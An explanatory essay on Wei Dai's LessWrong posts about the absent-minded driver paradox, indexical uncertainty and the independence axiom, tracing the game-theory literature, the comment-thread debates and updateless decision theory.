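# Wei Dai on the Absent-Minded Driver and Indexical Uncertainty

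## The absent-minded driver and why it looks like a paradox

Wei Dai is a cryptographer who wrote the Crypto++ code library and proposed b-money, a 1998 design for digital cash that the bitcoin white paper later cited. In 2009 Dai published two short posts on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI. "Indexical Uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence" appeared on 7 June and "The Absent-Minded Driver" on 16 September, according to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*. In both posts, Dai considers how to choose when you don't know where or when you are, and doubts that you can simply put a probability on each possible location and then decide as usual.

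Carrying on as usual means maximizing expected utility. The agent assigns each outcome a number, its utility, for how much it wants that outcome. For each option, it averages these numbers, weighted by how likely the outcomes are, and it takes the option with the highest average. Ordinarily the probabilities concern what the world is like, such as whether it will rain or which card is on top of the deck. Indexical uncertainty is uncertainty about one's own place in the world. A passenger who dozes off on a train may know the whole route and the timetable and still not know which stop she is at.

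Forgetting is one way to get into that position. Game theorists model it by grouping the decision points that an agent cannot tell apart into an "information set". The agent has perfect recall if, for any two points in the same set, it made the same earlier choices and passed through the same earlier information sets to get there. Otherwise the problem has imperfect recall, meaning the agent has lost information it once had. Battigalli (1997), in *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern had already treated a bridge partnership as a single forgetful player. Game theorists then mostly left such cases out until the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein returned to them.

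In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) gave the name absentmindedness to an extreme form of imperfect recall in which two points in one information set lie on the same path. The agent can pass one point and reach the other without knowing that anything has happened in between. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) still uses the word in that sense.

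### The drive home

In their example, a man sits in a bar late at night, planning his trip home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), and the second leads home (payoff 4). If he passes both, he ends up at a motel (payoff 1). He cannot tell the intersections apart or remember whether he has already passed one, and he knows this.

If he can't randomize, he has only two plans, because he can't plan to act differently at two exits he can't tell apart. Always exiting takes him off at the first exit, for a payoff of 0, and always continuing takes him to the motel, for a payoff of 1. Neither plan gets him home, and continuing is the better of the two.

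Now he arrives at an intersection. A driver who always continues passes each intersection once per trip, so he assigns probability 1/2 to being at each one. Exiting here has an expected payoff of ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, and continuing gets him 1, so he wants to exit. Yet his preferences haven't changed since the bar, and he has learned nothing new, because he already knew for certain that he would reach an intersection. The decision to exit isn't stable either. If he exits at intersections, he never reaches the second one, so this must be the first, and he should continue.

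Piccione and Rubinstein saw a conflict between two principles. The first is that someone who has chosen the best plan need not check it again unless their information or preferences change. The second is that one should always maximize expected payoff given one's current beliefs. With perfect recall, the two never conflict. In that case, it is a standard theorem that a plan is optimal exactly when it is time consistent, meaning that an agent who reviews it along the way never prefers a different plan for the rest of the problem.

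### Letting him randomize

The trouble might seem to come from considering only plans that don't let the driver randomize. Suppose instead that he continues with probability p at each intersection. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so his expected payoff at the start is 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p². Tossing a fair coin at each intersection gives an expected payoff of 1.25. The best choice is p = 2/3, which gives 4/3.

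He has to randomize separately at each intersection, because tossing a coin once in the bar would only let him choose between "always exit" and "always continue", and neither gets him home. Piccione and Rubinstein show that randomizing can beat the best deterministic plan only in problems with absentmindedness, a result they credit to a 1957 paper by Isbell.

The conflict remains, though. When the driver is at an intersection, α is the probability that it is the first one. Over 300 trips with p = 2/3, he arrives at the first intersection 300 times and at the second 200 times, so α = 300/500 = 0.6. In general, α = 1/(1 + p). Piccione and Rubinstein adopt this long-run frequency as their rule for beliefs. They also find it reasonable to divide each trip's probability equally among the intersections passed on it, and note that the example is just as paradoxical under that rule.

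From the first intersection, a driver who continues with probability p can expect 4p − 3p². From the second he can expect p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 3p. At an intersection he therefore maximizes

α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p).

With α fixed, the best choice is p = (7α − 3)/(6α), or 0 where that is negative. At α = 0.6, p is 1/3, and the driver calculates that switching from 2/3 to 1/3 raises his expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8. But judged from the bar, a driver who continues with probability 1/3 at every intersection earns only 1 on average, the same as if he drove straight to the motel.

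The imaginary gain comes from assuming that the driver reasoned differently at the first intersection. The 0.4 chance of being at the second intersection is right for a driver who continued with probability 2/3 at the first. But the two intersections look the same, so he would have reasoned the same way at the first. Had he acted on that reasoning there, he would reach the second intersection on one trip in three rather than two in three.

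Suppose he notices this and corrects α to fit his new plan. It becomes 3/4, and by the formula he should then continue with probability 1/2, so he has to correct α again. Substituting α = 1/(1 + p) shows that a driver whose current plan is p will prefer 2/3 − p/2. Starting from 2/3, he moves to 1/3, then 1/2, then 5/12, and the sequence converges to 4/9. That is the only plan he would not want to change, so Piccione and Rubinstein call it the only time-consistent one. Its expected payoff at the start is 32/27, about 1.19, which is less than the 4/3 he could have had. He would keep the plan of 2/3 only if he were certain of being at the first intersection, a belief they call unreasonable.

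### Three ways back to 2/3

The paper appeared in a journal symposium with a set of responses. In *More Absentmindedness*, Lipman (1997) wrote that the example "seems to have touched a nerve", and marvelled that a game with one player and one information set had drawn so many ideas from eminent people. Most of the responses defend the plan of 2/3 by changing the assumptions about either what the driver controls at an intersection or when he is allowed to replan.

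Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, attributed the paradox to how the problem is modelled. Gilboa argued that a decision problem can and should be written so that no information set contains two decision points on one path. The driver then becomes two agents, equally likely to act first, each of whom takes the other's behaviour as given. Suppose the other agent continues with probability 2/3. An agent who has to act is then first with probability 0.6, so exiting has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. If the agent is first, continuing leaves the other agent to act at the second intersection, for an expected payoff of ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 4 = 2. If the agent is second, continuing yields 1. The expected payoff of continuing is therefore 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 as well. The agent is indifferent and has no reason to depart from 2/3, and no other probability has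 this property when both agents use it. The agent's beliefs are the same as before, but the agent no longer imagines choosing for both intersections at once.

Piccione and Rubinstein already knew of this approach. Their original paper proves that every optimal plan passes a test of this kind, in which the driver treats his behaviour at any other intersection as fixed. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, defend much the same test under the name action-optimality and deny that there is a paradox. But in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), their response to the symposium, Piccione and Rubinstein found it hard to believe that anybody would think about the drive as Gilboa does. They also pointed to a second equilibrium in the two-agent game, where one agent always exits and the other always continues. Its expected payoff is 2, which no single absent-minded driver can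 achieve.

Huck and Müller (2000), in *Absent-minded drivers in the lab*, argued that standard experimental methods cannot make subjects absent-minded, so they tested Gilboa's game. When they repeatedly rematched subjects at random, they found strong support for the equilibrium that matches the plan of 2/3. This is decent evidence about how separate people play Gilboa's game, but it cannot settle whether one forgetful driver is playing that game, which is the point in dispute.

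Battigalli came at the problem from ordinary forgetting. Halpern and Pass (2016), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, give a convenient version of the kind of case Battigalli had in mind. Chance picks left or right with equal probability. The agent sees which, and can stop for a payoff of 2 or go on. If she goes on, she forgets what she saw and has to guess:

| Chance picked | Payoff if she guesses left | Payoff if she guesses right |
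|---|---|---|
| Left | 3 | −6 |
| Right | −2 | 4 |

Her best plan is to stop after left, go on after right, and guess right, for an average payoff of 3. But if she sees left, going on and guessing left looks better, since it gives her 3 instead of 2.

Battigalli objects that she can't carry this out. By the time she guesses, she has forgotten what she saw and that she changed her mind. She will assume she kept to the plan, guess "right", and lose 6. So an agent who reviews a plan should expect to follow the original plan at every later information set it can reach. Battigalli calls this constrained time consistency and proves that every optimal plan has it, though some poor plans have it too. The driver's original plan can reach the second intersection, so he may reconsider only what he does right now, and the calculation is again Gilboa's.

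Piccione and Rubinstein accept the idea for teams whose members communicate badly, but not as a general rule. They imagine an officer in the field who cannot describe the enemy's position to the artillery but can still tell it to open fire. Similarly, somebody might forget a detailed report but remember the decision it led to.

In one of the notions of consistency that Joseph Halpern defined, an agent who reviews a strategy assumes that the review is happening at the first point of the information set. For the driver that means α = 1, so the formula for the intersection reduces to 4p − 3p², which is maximized at p = 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein could not make much sense of the assumption. Perhaps the driver infers from his wish to change the plan that this must be his first chance to do so, but that doesn't explain why he infers nothing when he has no such wish.

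Halpern objected more fundamentally to information sets themselves, and Halpern and Pass repeat the objection. If the agent in the left-or-right game knows her current strategy and can change it, then she could switch strategies on seeing left, and she would still know her new strategy when she guesses. From that she could work out what chance did. The diagram of the game shows her as ignorant at that point because it does not record what she knows about her own strategy, and Halpern proposed a richer model that does. This looks like the most useful of the three responses because it identifies something that the standard description leaves out, whereas the other two are calculations from a chosen assumption.

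### What Piccione and Rubinstein made of it

They claimed that the usual model of a decision problem leaves out some necessary assumptions, and they were not surprised that the paradox goes away once somebody specifies them. The model doesn't say whether there is a planning stage, whether the driver can revise his plan more than once, or how much of his later behaviour he controls when he revises it. These questions don't need answers when the decision-maker has perfect recall. In that case, as Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) explain, limiting a review to the present action doesn't affect the outcome. For the absent-minded driver, it changes the answer from 4/9 to 2/3.

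They also objected to the idea that only the randomized version matters. A driver may have no randomizing device, and they thought the example was most paradoxical in that case.

Their reply contains one more variant. A program computes the rational strategy for problems like the driver's, and he runs it at each intersection. After giving its output, the program asks him to type Y to carry it out, or N to erase the program and install another, which will continue with some stated probability p* at every intersection. If the program really computes the rational strategy, it seems he should type Y whatever p* is. Suppose the program tells him to continue with probability 2/3, and he believes that he typed Y at any earlier intersection. Then α = 0.6, Y has an expected payoff of 1.6, and N has one of 1.6 + 1.2p* − 1.8p*², so N is better for every p* between 0 and 2/3. Y is the right answer every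 time only if the program tells him to continue with probability 4/9. (The reply prints "continue" with 5/9 here, but the algebra requires "exit".) They did not conclude from this that 4/9 is the right strategy, because, they added, it is easy to devise a test that it fails.

So they acknowledged that they had no resolution. In the original paper they called committing to 2/3 "obviously the normative rule of behavior", but they could not settle how a driver who is already on the road should reason his way to it. Besides splitting him into several selves, they mentioned one other way out, which is to stop maximizing expected utility on such beliefs. In Leonard Savage's classic theory of choice, a state of the world holds regardless of what the agent does. "Being at the second intersection" does not fit that definition, because the driver gets there only by having continued at the first.

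## The copied person and the vaccine buttons: Wei Dai's case against the axiom of independence

Three months before writing about the driver, Dai suggested in *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* that expected utility theory may not apply when you are uncertain where you are, because the axiom of independence stops making sense. Dai had searched the web for the two terms together and found nothing, so he asked LessWrong readers whether this was a new observation or a mistake.

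### What the axiom says

Suppose you would rather win a bicycle than a kayak, and you can choose one of two tickets for a coin toss. On heads, the first ticket wins the bicycle and the second wins the kayak. On tails, both win a toaster. You should take the first ticket, because it gets you the prize you prefer on heads and the same prize as the other ticket on tails. Your choice should stay the same however much you like toasters, and even if both tickets brought a parking fine on tails instead.

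The axiom of independence generalizes this. For any A, B and C, and any probability q above zero, you prefer A to B if and only if you prefer "A with probability q, otherwise C" to "B with probability q, otherwise C". Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived expected utility maximization from this axiom and three others. *On The Independence Axiom*, a later LessWrong essay that rejects the axiom, explains that it is the one that forces preferences to be linear in probabilities.

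Dai was interested in the shortcut the axiom allows. When you calculate an option's expected utility, you can judge its consequences in each possible world separately, since only one of those worlds is actual. The toaster can't affect the value of the bicycle because you will never own both.

### Two places in one world

Locations are different because if you don't know which of two rooms you are in, both rooms still exist and things happen in both. What happens in one can physically affect the other, and then it isn't clear what "the consequences of a choice at a location" are. For example, exiting at the second intersection gets the absent-minded driver home only because he didn't exit at the first. Even without any physical effect, how much you want something to happen in one room may depend on what happens in the other. The consequences in each room are then clear, but they have no utility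 of their own.

Dai added an example to the post after a reader complained that it had none. Somebody copies you while you sleep, and the two of you wake up in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives whoever presses it vaccine A, and button B gives them vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the clone. You both want at least one of you to get an effective vaccine.

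Dai gives no numbers, but suppose exactly one of the vaccines works and each is equally likely to be the one. The copies and their rooms are identical, so both copies press the same button.

| Button | Original gets | Clone gets | Chance that I am immune | Chance that at least one of us is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B | B | B | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| C | A | B | 1/2 | 1 |

Every button gives "me" the same chance, but only C guarantees the goal. If you think you are equally likely to be the original or the clone, pressing C and tossing a coin between A and B both give you a 1/2 chance of each vaccine. But when each copy tosses its own coin, they choose the same vaccine half the time, and the chance of meeting the goal is only 3/4. Two options can therefore give you the same chances as an individual copy and still differ in value.

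Dai presents this as a dilemma about what to count as a consequence. If a consequence is local, such as "I get vaccine A", you can't assign it a utility, because you want it if your counterpart gets B but not if they get A. If it is global, such as "we both get vaccine A", you can assign it a utility, but that utility is the same whether you are the original or the clone, so the probability of being one or the other doesn't affect the decision.

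No choice of local utilities avoids the first problem. Let f(A) and f(B) be the values of the original getting each vaccine, and g(A) and g(B) the values for the clone, with any location probabilities multiplied in. To match the chances of success, we need f(A) + g(A) = 1/2 and f(B) + g(B) = 1/2. We also need f(A) + g(B) = 1 and f(B) + g(A) = 1, since success is certain whenever the vaccines differ. The same four terms would then have to add up to 1 by the first pair of equations and 2 by the second, which is impossible whatever probability you assign to being the original.

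### Does the case violate the axiom?

When readers asked what this had to do with independence, Dai spelled it out. Let A mean "I'm immunized with vaccine A", let B mean the same for vaccine B, and let q be the probability of being the original. The axiom holds for every C, so we can substitute A for C and then B for C. It follows that you prefer

qA + (1 − q)A to qB + (1 − q)A

if and only if you prefer

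qA + (1 − q)B to qB + (1 − q)B.

Dai reads the first term of each expression as what happens to the original and the second as what happens to the clone. The first preference then means you would rather both copies get A than the original get B and the clone get A. With the numbers above, that is preferring a chance of 1/2 to a certainty, so you don't have this preference. The second means you would rather the original get A and the clone get B than both get B, and you do have this preference. The axiom requires you to have both preferences or neither.

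One commenter objected that Dai was assuming a preference for A over B just after saying that such a preference makes no sense. But the derivation doesn't need that assumption, because the axiom requires you to hold both of the other two preferences or neither, whether or not you prefer A to B.

A bigger problem is the plus sign. In the axiom, qA + (1 − q)B is a gamble that ends in A or in B, but in the vaccine case both things happen, one to each copy. Expected utility theory doesn't require you to put separate values on things that you get together. A left shoe is worth more to someone who has the right one, and this doesn't violate the axiom, which is about prizes of which you will get only one. Dai comes close to making this point, noting that if A stands for global consequences, the formula would describe two different sets of global consequences in the same world, which is nonsensical.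 So the case seems to show that the axiom doesn't apply to locations, rather than that rational people violate it.

In March 2024 a new commenter pressed a similar point and compared the case to an old counterexample about a parent with one car to give away. The parent is indifferent between giving it to the son and giving it to the daughter, but would rather toss a coin than pick one. That looks like a violation of independence, because a mixture of two equally good outcomes should be as good as either. The usual defence is that a fair toss is part of the outcome. *On The Independence Axiom* objects that if you can always enrich the outcomes like this, no behaviour could count as a violation. That worry is reasonable for the parent but has less force against the vaccine case, where the goal explicitly refers to both copies. A description of the outcome that leaves one of them out is incomplete,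 so explaining why C is better doesn't require adding a feeling or a taste for fairness.

Dai largely agreed, and guessed that the mistake fifteen years earlier had been uncritically assuming causal decision theory, in which you judge an act only by what it causes. A causal reasoner would see C as a 50% chance of getting A and a 50% chance of getting B, and strictly preferring that to either vaccine would violate independence. In evidential decision theory, you judge an act by what you should expect if you perform it. Pressing C is strong evidence that your copy presses C too, so you should expect two different vaccines, and preferring C doesn't violate independence. Dai concluded that this half of the post was more of an argument against causal decision theory than against independence, though the half about physical interaction might still work.

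The commenter wasn't sure that causal reasoners would get it wrong, because they too should expect some chance that the other copy presses C. The arithmetic supports this. Suppose the other copy presses C with probability r and otherwise presses A or B. If you toss a coin between A and B, the vaccines differ half the time whatever the other copy does, so the goal is met with probability 3/4. If you press C, the probability is 3/4 + r/4. A causal reasoner who counts both copies will therefore see that C is better than the coin whenever r is above zero. The two options looked equal because the reasoner ignored the other copy. Causal reasoning can still fail if each copy is sure that the other will press A, because each will then press B and the chance of success is back to 1/2.

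### The buttons that pay

Another commenter gave an example of physical interaction. You enter a room and press one of two buttons. Button X pays $100 with probability p every time. Button Y pays $150 with the same probability, but only if it hasn't paid before. Then somebody erases your memory and you play once more, unable to tell the second visit from the first. (Here p is the button's chance of paying, not the driver's probability of continuing.)

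Without a way to randomize, you will press the same button both times. Pressing X twice earns an average of 200p dollars. Pressing Y twice earns $150 unless both presses fail, for an average of 150(1 − (1 − p)²) = 300p − 150p² dollars. Y's average exceeds X's by 50p(2 − 3p), so Y is better only when p is below 2/3. At p = 1/2, Y averages $112.50 and X averages $100. At p = 0.9, Y averages $148.50 and X averages $180.

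This seems to violate independence, which implies that if you prefer $150 to $100, you should prefer any chance p of $150 to the same chance of $100. The commenter's explanation was that Y doesn't offer a chance p. Any given press has a 1/2 chance of being the second, in which case Y has already paid with probability p. The chance that a press of Y pays is therefore p(1 − p/2), and the axiom applies when the gambles are compared using that chance.

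That is correct, but the correction assumes that you press Y on the other visit as well. If you had pressed X there, pressing Y would bring its reward with the full probability p. The value of pressing Y on one visit therefore depends on what you do on the other. Dai's argument doesn't refute the axiom, but it does show that you can't use the axiom to value each visit separately.

Some readers wondered whether this was about indexical uncertainty or just amnesia. The reply was that amnesia is a standard way to put your mind in the same state in two situations, and that a second person could take the place of your later self if neither of you knew who went first. The author of the game pointed out that you would then have to predict the other player, who is also predicting you. But two players who share their winnings and can talk beforehand can agree that one will press X and the other Y,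 for an average of 250p, which the forgetful player can't do. With that option available, pressing Y twice beats the best alternative only when p is below 1/3.

### Locations as states, and the room-number game

The bluntest reply was that there is no problem, because being somewhere else is a different state of the world and you can compute the utility of each state. The same commenter argued that a description of the world is incomplete if it doesn't tell you who you are. Someone else called this a refusal to answer, since you could run a person as software and give them perfect amnesia.

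You can treat the vaccine case this way. There are four states, because either vaccine may be the one that works and you may be either copy. Pressing C meets the goal in all four, while pressing A meets it only in the two where vaccine A works. This gives the right answer only if you count what happens to both copies and assume that they press the same button, and then it makes no difference how likely you are to be the original.

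A commenter called cousin_it restated the case without copies or vaccines. Two test subjects sit in separate rooms, numbered 1 and 2, and neither knows which room they are in. Each has buttons marked "1", "2" and "my room number". Each gets $100 if their presses correspond to different numbers, and nothing otherwise. Both should obviously press "my room number", and cousin_it asked what had been so interesting about the problem.

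Dai replied that the paradox disappears because game theory already accounts for how the players' choices interact. The post was aimed at the standard approach of calculating a probability for each location and then maximizing expected utility. In cousin_it's version, the probability of being in room 1 never enters the calculation, "so do such probabilities mean anything?" Another commenter thought the probabilities had only happened to cancel out and that evolutionary game theory covers the general case, with the frequencies of different types in a population playing the role of location probabilities. Dai asked for a worked example, but nobody provided one.

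### Whole strategies

Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong contributor, thought that Dai hadn't gone far enough and that independence is only an approximation for any kind of uncertainty. In his view, two places in one world can influence each other through ordinary physics, while two possible worlds can do so only through a mind that can work out what would have happened in the other one. His standard example is counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a coin and, on tails, asks you for $100. On heads it would have paid you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would hand over the $100 on tails. Being someone who pays is worth $4,950 on average before the toss, although paying gets you nothing once you have seen tails. One commenter said to keep the money, because the game is over by then.

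This claim is much more contentious than Dai's because it depends on an unusual predictor and on caring about a world you know isn't actual. The vaccine case needs only two copies with a common goal.

Nesov's remedy is useful even if you reject the broader claim. You compare whole strategies instead of single actions, and each strategy must do the same thing in situations you can't tell apart. In the vaccine case, you compare the rows of the table. Each strategy leads to a gamble over complete worlds, only one of which will be actual, so you can apply the axiom to those gambles. In a comment on *On The Independence Axiom*, Dai recalled that this discussion informed the write-up of updateless decision theory two months later.

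A further comment shows why the location probabilities disappear. Two players with three actions each have nine possible combinations of actions. If you attach your preferences to these combinations, you can express any preference, but every combination involves both players, so none of them stands for being one player rather than the other. If you instead list six items, three for each player, you can take the total weight on a player's three items as the probability of being that player, but you can't express a preference that depends on how the actions combine, which the vaccine case requires.

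Dai concluded that, if the argument is right, some extended decision theory will have to give "probability of being at a location" an instrumental meaning by specifying what an agent uses the number for. Until then, Dai wrote, it isn't completely clear what people disagree about when they argue over such probabilities, as in the debates about the Sleeping Beauty problem and whether we live in a simulation.

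## Wei Dai's solution to the driver problem and the dispute over it

Game theorists had already used the probability of being at a location, α, in the driver problem. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry let the driver use α but restrict what he can decide with it. Dai's September post, which has the same title, is mainly about their paper. In it, he asks why they thought the driver needed α at all.

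### One intersection at a time

Aumann, Hart and Perry start from two premises, which Piccione and Rubinstein quote in their reply. The first is that when the driver is at one intersection, he can determine what he does there but not what he does at the other. The second is that he follows the same reasoning at both intersections and knows this. So he treats his action at the other intersection as fixed while he compares his options, but he accepts only an answer he would be content to give at both.

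Suppose he continues with probability q at the other intersection and is choosing p for this one. As before, α = 1/(1 + q). If this is the first, continuing takes him to an intersection worth 4(1 − q) + q = 4 − 3q, and he can expect p(4 − 3q). If it is the second, he can expect 4 − 3p. Weighting these by their probabilities gives

[p(4 − 3q) + q(4 − 3p)]/(1 + q).

As p rises, the expected payoff changes at the rate (4 − 6q)/(1 + q). This rate is positive when q is below 2/3, so he should continue with probability 1. It is negative when q is above 2/3, so he should exit with probability 1. At exactly 2/3 he is indifferent, like the agents in Gilboa's game. Aumann, Hart and Perry call a probability action-optimal if it is best at the current intersection when he also uses it at the other, and only 2/3 qualifies.

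If the driver can't randomize, neither choice qualifies. The rate is 4 if he always exits elsewhere and −1 if he always continues elsewhere, so each choice makes the other look better, as in the original version of the paradox.

This calculation agrees with the one in the bar because both add up the same effects. The planned payoff, 4p − 3p², changes at the rate 4 − 6p. A small change to the plan changes what he does at both intersections, and this rate is the sum of the effects at each. The calculation at the intersection divides that sum by 1 + q, the average number of intersections he reaches per trip, so both rates are zero at the same probability. Aumann, Hart and Perry, who saw no conflict between the two stages, first called Piccione and Rubinstein's analysis "unsound", then softened this to "questionable" when they revised their paper in December 1996.

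Piccione and Rubinstein found the premises plausible but not compelling. Aumann, Hart and Perry had dismissed the idea that the driver could control his action at the other intersection as a "mysterious psychic process". Piccione and Rubinstein asked what mysterious psychic process convinces him that changing his action now is a one-off and not evidence of what he will do later in identical circumstances. They also rejected the demand for an explicit scenario that displays a paradox, pointing out that nobody can produce the barber who shaves all and only those who don't shave themselves, either.

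Their question about evidence is a good one, because the second premise says that the driver's reasoning will be the same at both intersections. He therefore knows that p won't change while q stays fixed. The usual defence is that he is only using such a change to test an answer, not predicting it, as game theorists do when they check that no player would gain by changing strategy alone. That is reasonable, but such a test can only rule answers out, so if several pass, he needs another way to choose between them.

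### Three intersections

Aumann, Hart and Perry gave an example where this happens, which dadadarren (2021), in *Absent-Minded Driver and Self-Locating Probabilities*, discusses at length. The road now has three intersections that the driver can't tell apart. Exiting pays 7 at the first, 0 at the second and 22 at the third, and passing all three pays 2. At the start, the expected payoff is

7(1 − p) + 22p²(1 − p) + 2p³ = 7 − 7p + 22p² − 20p³.

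The best plan is to exit at the first opportunity, for a payoff of 7. But three probabilities are action-optimal:

| Probability of continuing | Expected payoff at the start | Expected payoff at an intersection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 7/30 | 6.31 | 6.37 |
| 1/2 | 6.5 | 7.14 |

The middle row is particularly odd because the driver would do better to slightly raise or lower his probability from 7/30 at every intersection. That probability passes the test because he considers changing it at only one intersection, and that change doesn't affect his expected payoff.

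The case for switching looks stronger in the last row, where p = 1/2. The driver reaches the second intersection on half his trips and the third on a quarter, so his probabilities of being at the first, second and third are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. His expected payoffs from those intersections are 6.5, 6 and 12, which gives a weighted average of 50/7, or about 7.14. That is more than the 7 he gets by exiting, so a driver who planned to exit seems to have a reason to switch to 1/2 when he gets to an intersection.

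If he switched, he would earn 6.5 per trip. The 50/7 is an average over the intersections he reaches, so it counts his longer trips more than once. Aumann, Hart and Perry reject the switch for a different reason. As dadadarren explains it, they see the driver as playing a coordination game with himself, in which no player can choose the equilibrium alone. Because he is absent-minded, he can coordinate only before he sets out, when he should choose p = 0.

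This seemed ad hoc to dadadarren, because even separate people in a coordination game might well settle on the equilibrium with the highest payoff. A further objection, which is harder to answer, is that the expected payoff at the intersection plays no part in the decision. The best plan is always action-optimal, and on this account the driver always chooses it, no matter how much another action-optimal probability seems to offer at the intersection.

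### Why not just work out the plan again?

Dai had raised similar complaints in 2009. Action-optimality is more complicated than planning-optimality and still requires a probability of being at the first intersection. Several answers can satisfy it when only one is best. If the driver can't randomize, no answer satisfies it, although "always continue" is still the best plan. Dai asked why he shouldn't simply remember the best plan, or work it out again at each intersection, and then follow it. He wrote that Aumann, Hart and Perry "never bothered to argue against it".

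This would also deal with the coordination problem. The driver knows the road map wherever he is, so at any intersection he can do the same calculation he would have done at the bar and get the same answer. In the three-intersection example, he gets p = 0 even if he never made a plan. The only addition he might need is a fixed rule for breaking ties between equally good plans.

The post offered several guesses about why professionals hadn't proposed this. Perhaps it was too obvious to publish, or seemed too alien to put into practice. Ignoring the probability of being at the first intersection is counterintuitive. Aumann won his Nobel Prize for work in game theory, and action-optimality looks like game theory. The professionals also weren't thinking of an AI that can modify itself to use any decision theory, and they were trying to solve one puzzle about inconsistency over time rather than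 many puzzles at once.

A reader, Carl Shulman, suggested another explanation. Decision theorists had already accepted that rational agents do badly in some easy problems and would want to bind themselves in advance, so one more such case would not have seemed a reason to redefine rationality. Dai took this as an argument for collecting the problems first and proposing solutions later. Someone else advised asking the authors instead of guessing, but Dai was more interested in what could explain such a mistake than in what had caused this one.

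None of these guesses is evidence that recomputing the plan is right. They also presuppose that the professionals had missed something, which Dai's critics later disputed.

### The driver as a program

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Dai had written up the month before, turns the advice to recompute the plan into a general rule. An ordinary agent observes something, updates its probabilities, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. A UDT agent doesn't update. It considers every possible mapping from inputs to actions and works out what would happen if it followed that mapping wherever it had to act. It picks the mapping with the highest expected utility under its initial probabilities, then takes the action that mapping prescribes for the input it has received.

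In UDT1, the first version, the agent is a procedure called S, and a "world program" describes the situation by running S wherever the agent makes a decision. Dai's world program for the driver first runs S on a random string i. If S returns EXIT, the payoff is 0. Otherwise the program runs S on a second random string j, and the payoff is 4 if S returns EXIT and 1 if it doesn't. S calculates that the average payoff over all values of i and j is highest when it returns EXIT for a third of its possible inputs, so it does that.

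We can check this with dice. Suppose the driver rolls a die at each intersection and exits on a 1 or a 2. Of the 36 equally likely pairs of rolls, 12 take him off at the first exit, 8 take him home and 16 take him to the motel. The average payoff is (8 × 4 + 16 × 1)/36 = 4/3. Any two numbers would give the same average. If he has no dice, S receives no random input and must return the same answer both times, so it returns CONTINUE for a payoff of 1.

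This solution doesn't use α. The world program contains two calls to S, and each mapping determines what happens at both, so S doesn't need to identify which call it is answering. A reader, SilasBarta, asked how UDT arrived at the idea of optimizing a probability. Dai explained that UDT searches through the mappings rather than optimizing a probability, and that the best mappings here happen to be those that return EXIT for a third of the inputs.

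SilasBarta was also uneasy that adding randomness could improve a decision procedure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, replied that this was a very special case. A simple deterministic procedure would do better if the driver could remember his past actions, but the problem rules that out, and the remaining deterministic procedures are all bad. Another commenter thought of a random number generator as a poor kind of memory, since it has to keep track of something to avoid producing the same number every time. That is true of the pseudo-random generators in computers, but somebody pointed out that a driver could use radioactive decay instead.

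### A driver with a hint

UDT doesn't stop the driver from using information about where he is. SilasBarta had calculated that a hint about which intersection he is at is worth following only if it is right more than about 52% of the time, and should otherwise be ignored. Dai replied that the calculation considered only a driver who obeys the hint completely. The driver can instead let the hint shift his probability of continuing.

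In one of Dai's examples, chance picks the hints before the trip begins. With probability 0.4 the driver will see "X", meaning the first intersection, at both. With probability 0.4 he will see "Y", meaning the second, at both. With probability 0.2 he will see the correct letter at each. Let p be his probability of continuing after "X" and q his probability of continuing after "Y". At the start, his expected payoff is

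0.4(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4q − 3q²) + 0.2(4p − 3pq).

His expected payoff is highest, at about 1.42, when he continues with probability 8/9 after "X" and 4/9 after "Y". Ignoring the hint gives him 4/3 at most. If he obeys it, always continuing after "X" and exiting after "Y", he gets only 1.2, because he takes the first exit 40% of the time and ends up at the motel another 40%.

A driver can always choose a mapping that ignores extra information, so with UDT a hint can't make the best plan worse. Even a hint that is right only 51% of the time helps slightly. In Dai's version with chances of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, the best payoff is 1.3339, compared with 1.3333 without a hint.

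SilasBarta insisted at first that obeying the hint in the 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 case was worth 1.68. The hint at each intersection is correct with probability 0.6, so if the two hints were independent, obeying them would be worth 0.6 × (0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1) = 1.68. But Dai's hints are not independent, because a driver who has seen "X" at the first intersection will see "X" again two times in three. SilasBarta later accepted that Dai's solution was correct for Dai's version.

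Knowing how reliable a hint is at each intersection isn't enough for the driver to decide how to use it. At 60% reliability, obeying the hint can be much better or clearly worse than ignoring it, depending on how the hints at the two intersections are correlated. The location probabilities can also be misleading. Under the best plan, a driver who sees "Y" is still more likely to be at the first intersection than the second, with probability 9/17. UDT never needs this probability, because the world program already specifies how the hints are related.

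### Did Dai misread the paper?

In 2010 a commenter called Perplexed attacked the post as "snarky" and condescending to game theorists. Perplexed argued that Dai had misunderstood Aumann, Hart and Perry, who had never abandoned planning-optimality and were only showing how to do the calculation correctly if you insist on reasoning from the intersection.

Dai couldn't find that point in the paper. Aumann, Hart and Perry ask how the driver should reason at the action stage, then immediately describe action-optimality. In their three-intersection example, they write that the driver should choose the best plan before he starts, and that if he picks one of the other two stable probabilities by mistake, he should stick to it. If he chose something else, or nothing at all, he "will have some hard thinking to do". Dai asked why the driver would need to think hard if he could just work out the best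 plan again.

Perplexed had also relied on a footnote that describes an action-optimal probability as an equilibrium of a game between the driver at this intersection and the driver at the other. Dai replied that this didn't support recomputing the plan, and Perplexed agreed: "I blew it in offering that as evidence." Perplexed had suggested that a course in game theory would have prevented Dai's mistake, but Dai had taken one at graduate level and Perplexed hadn't taken any.

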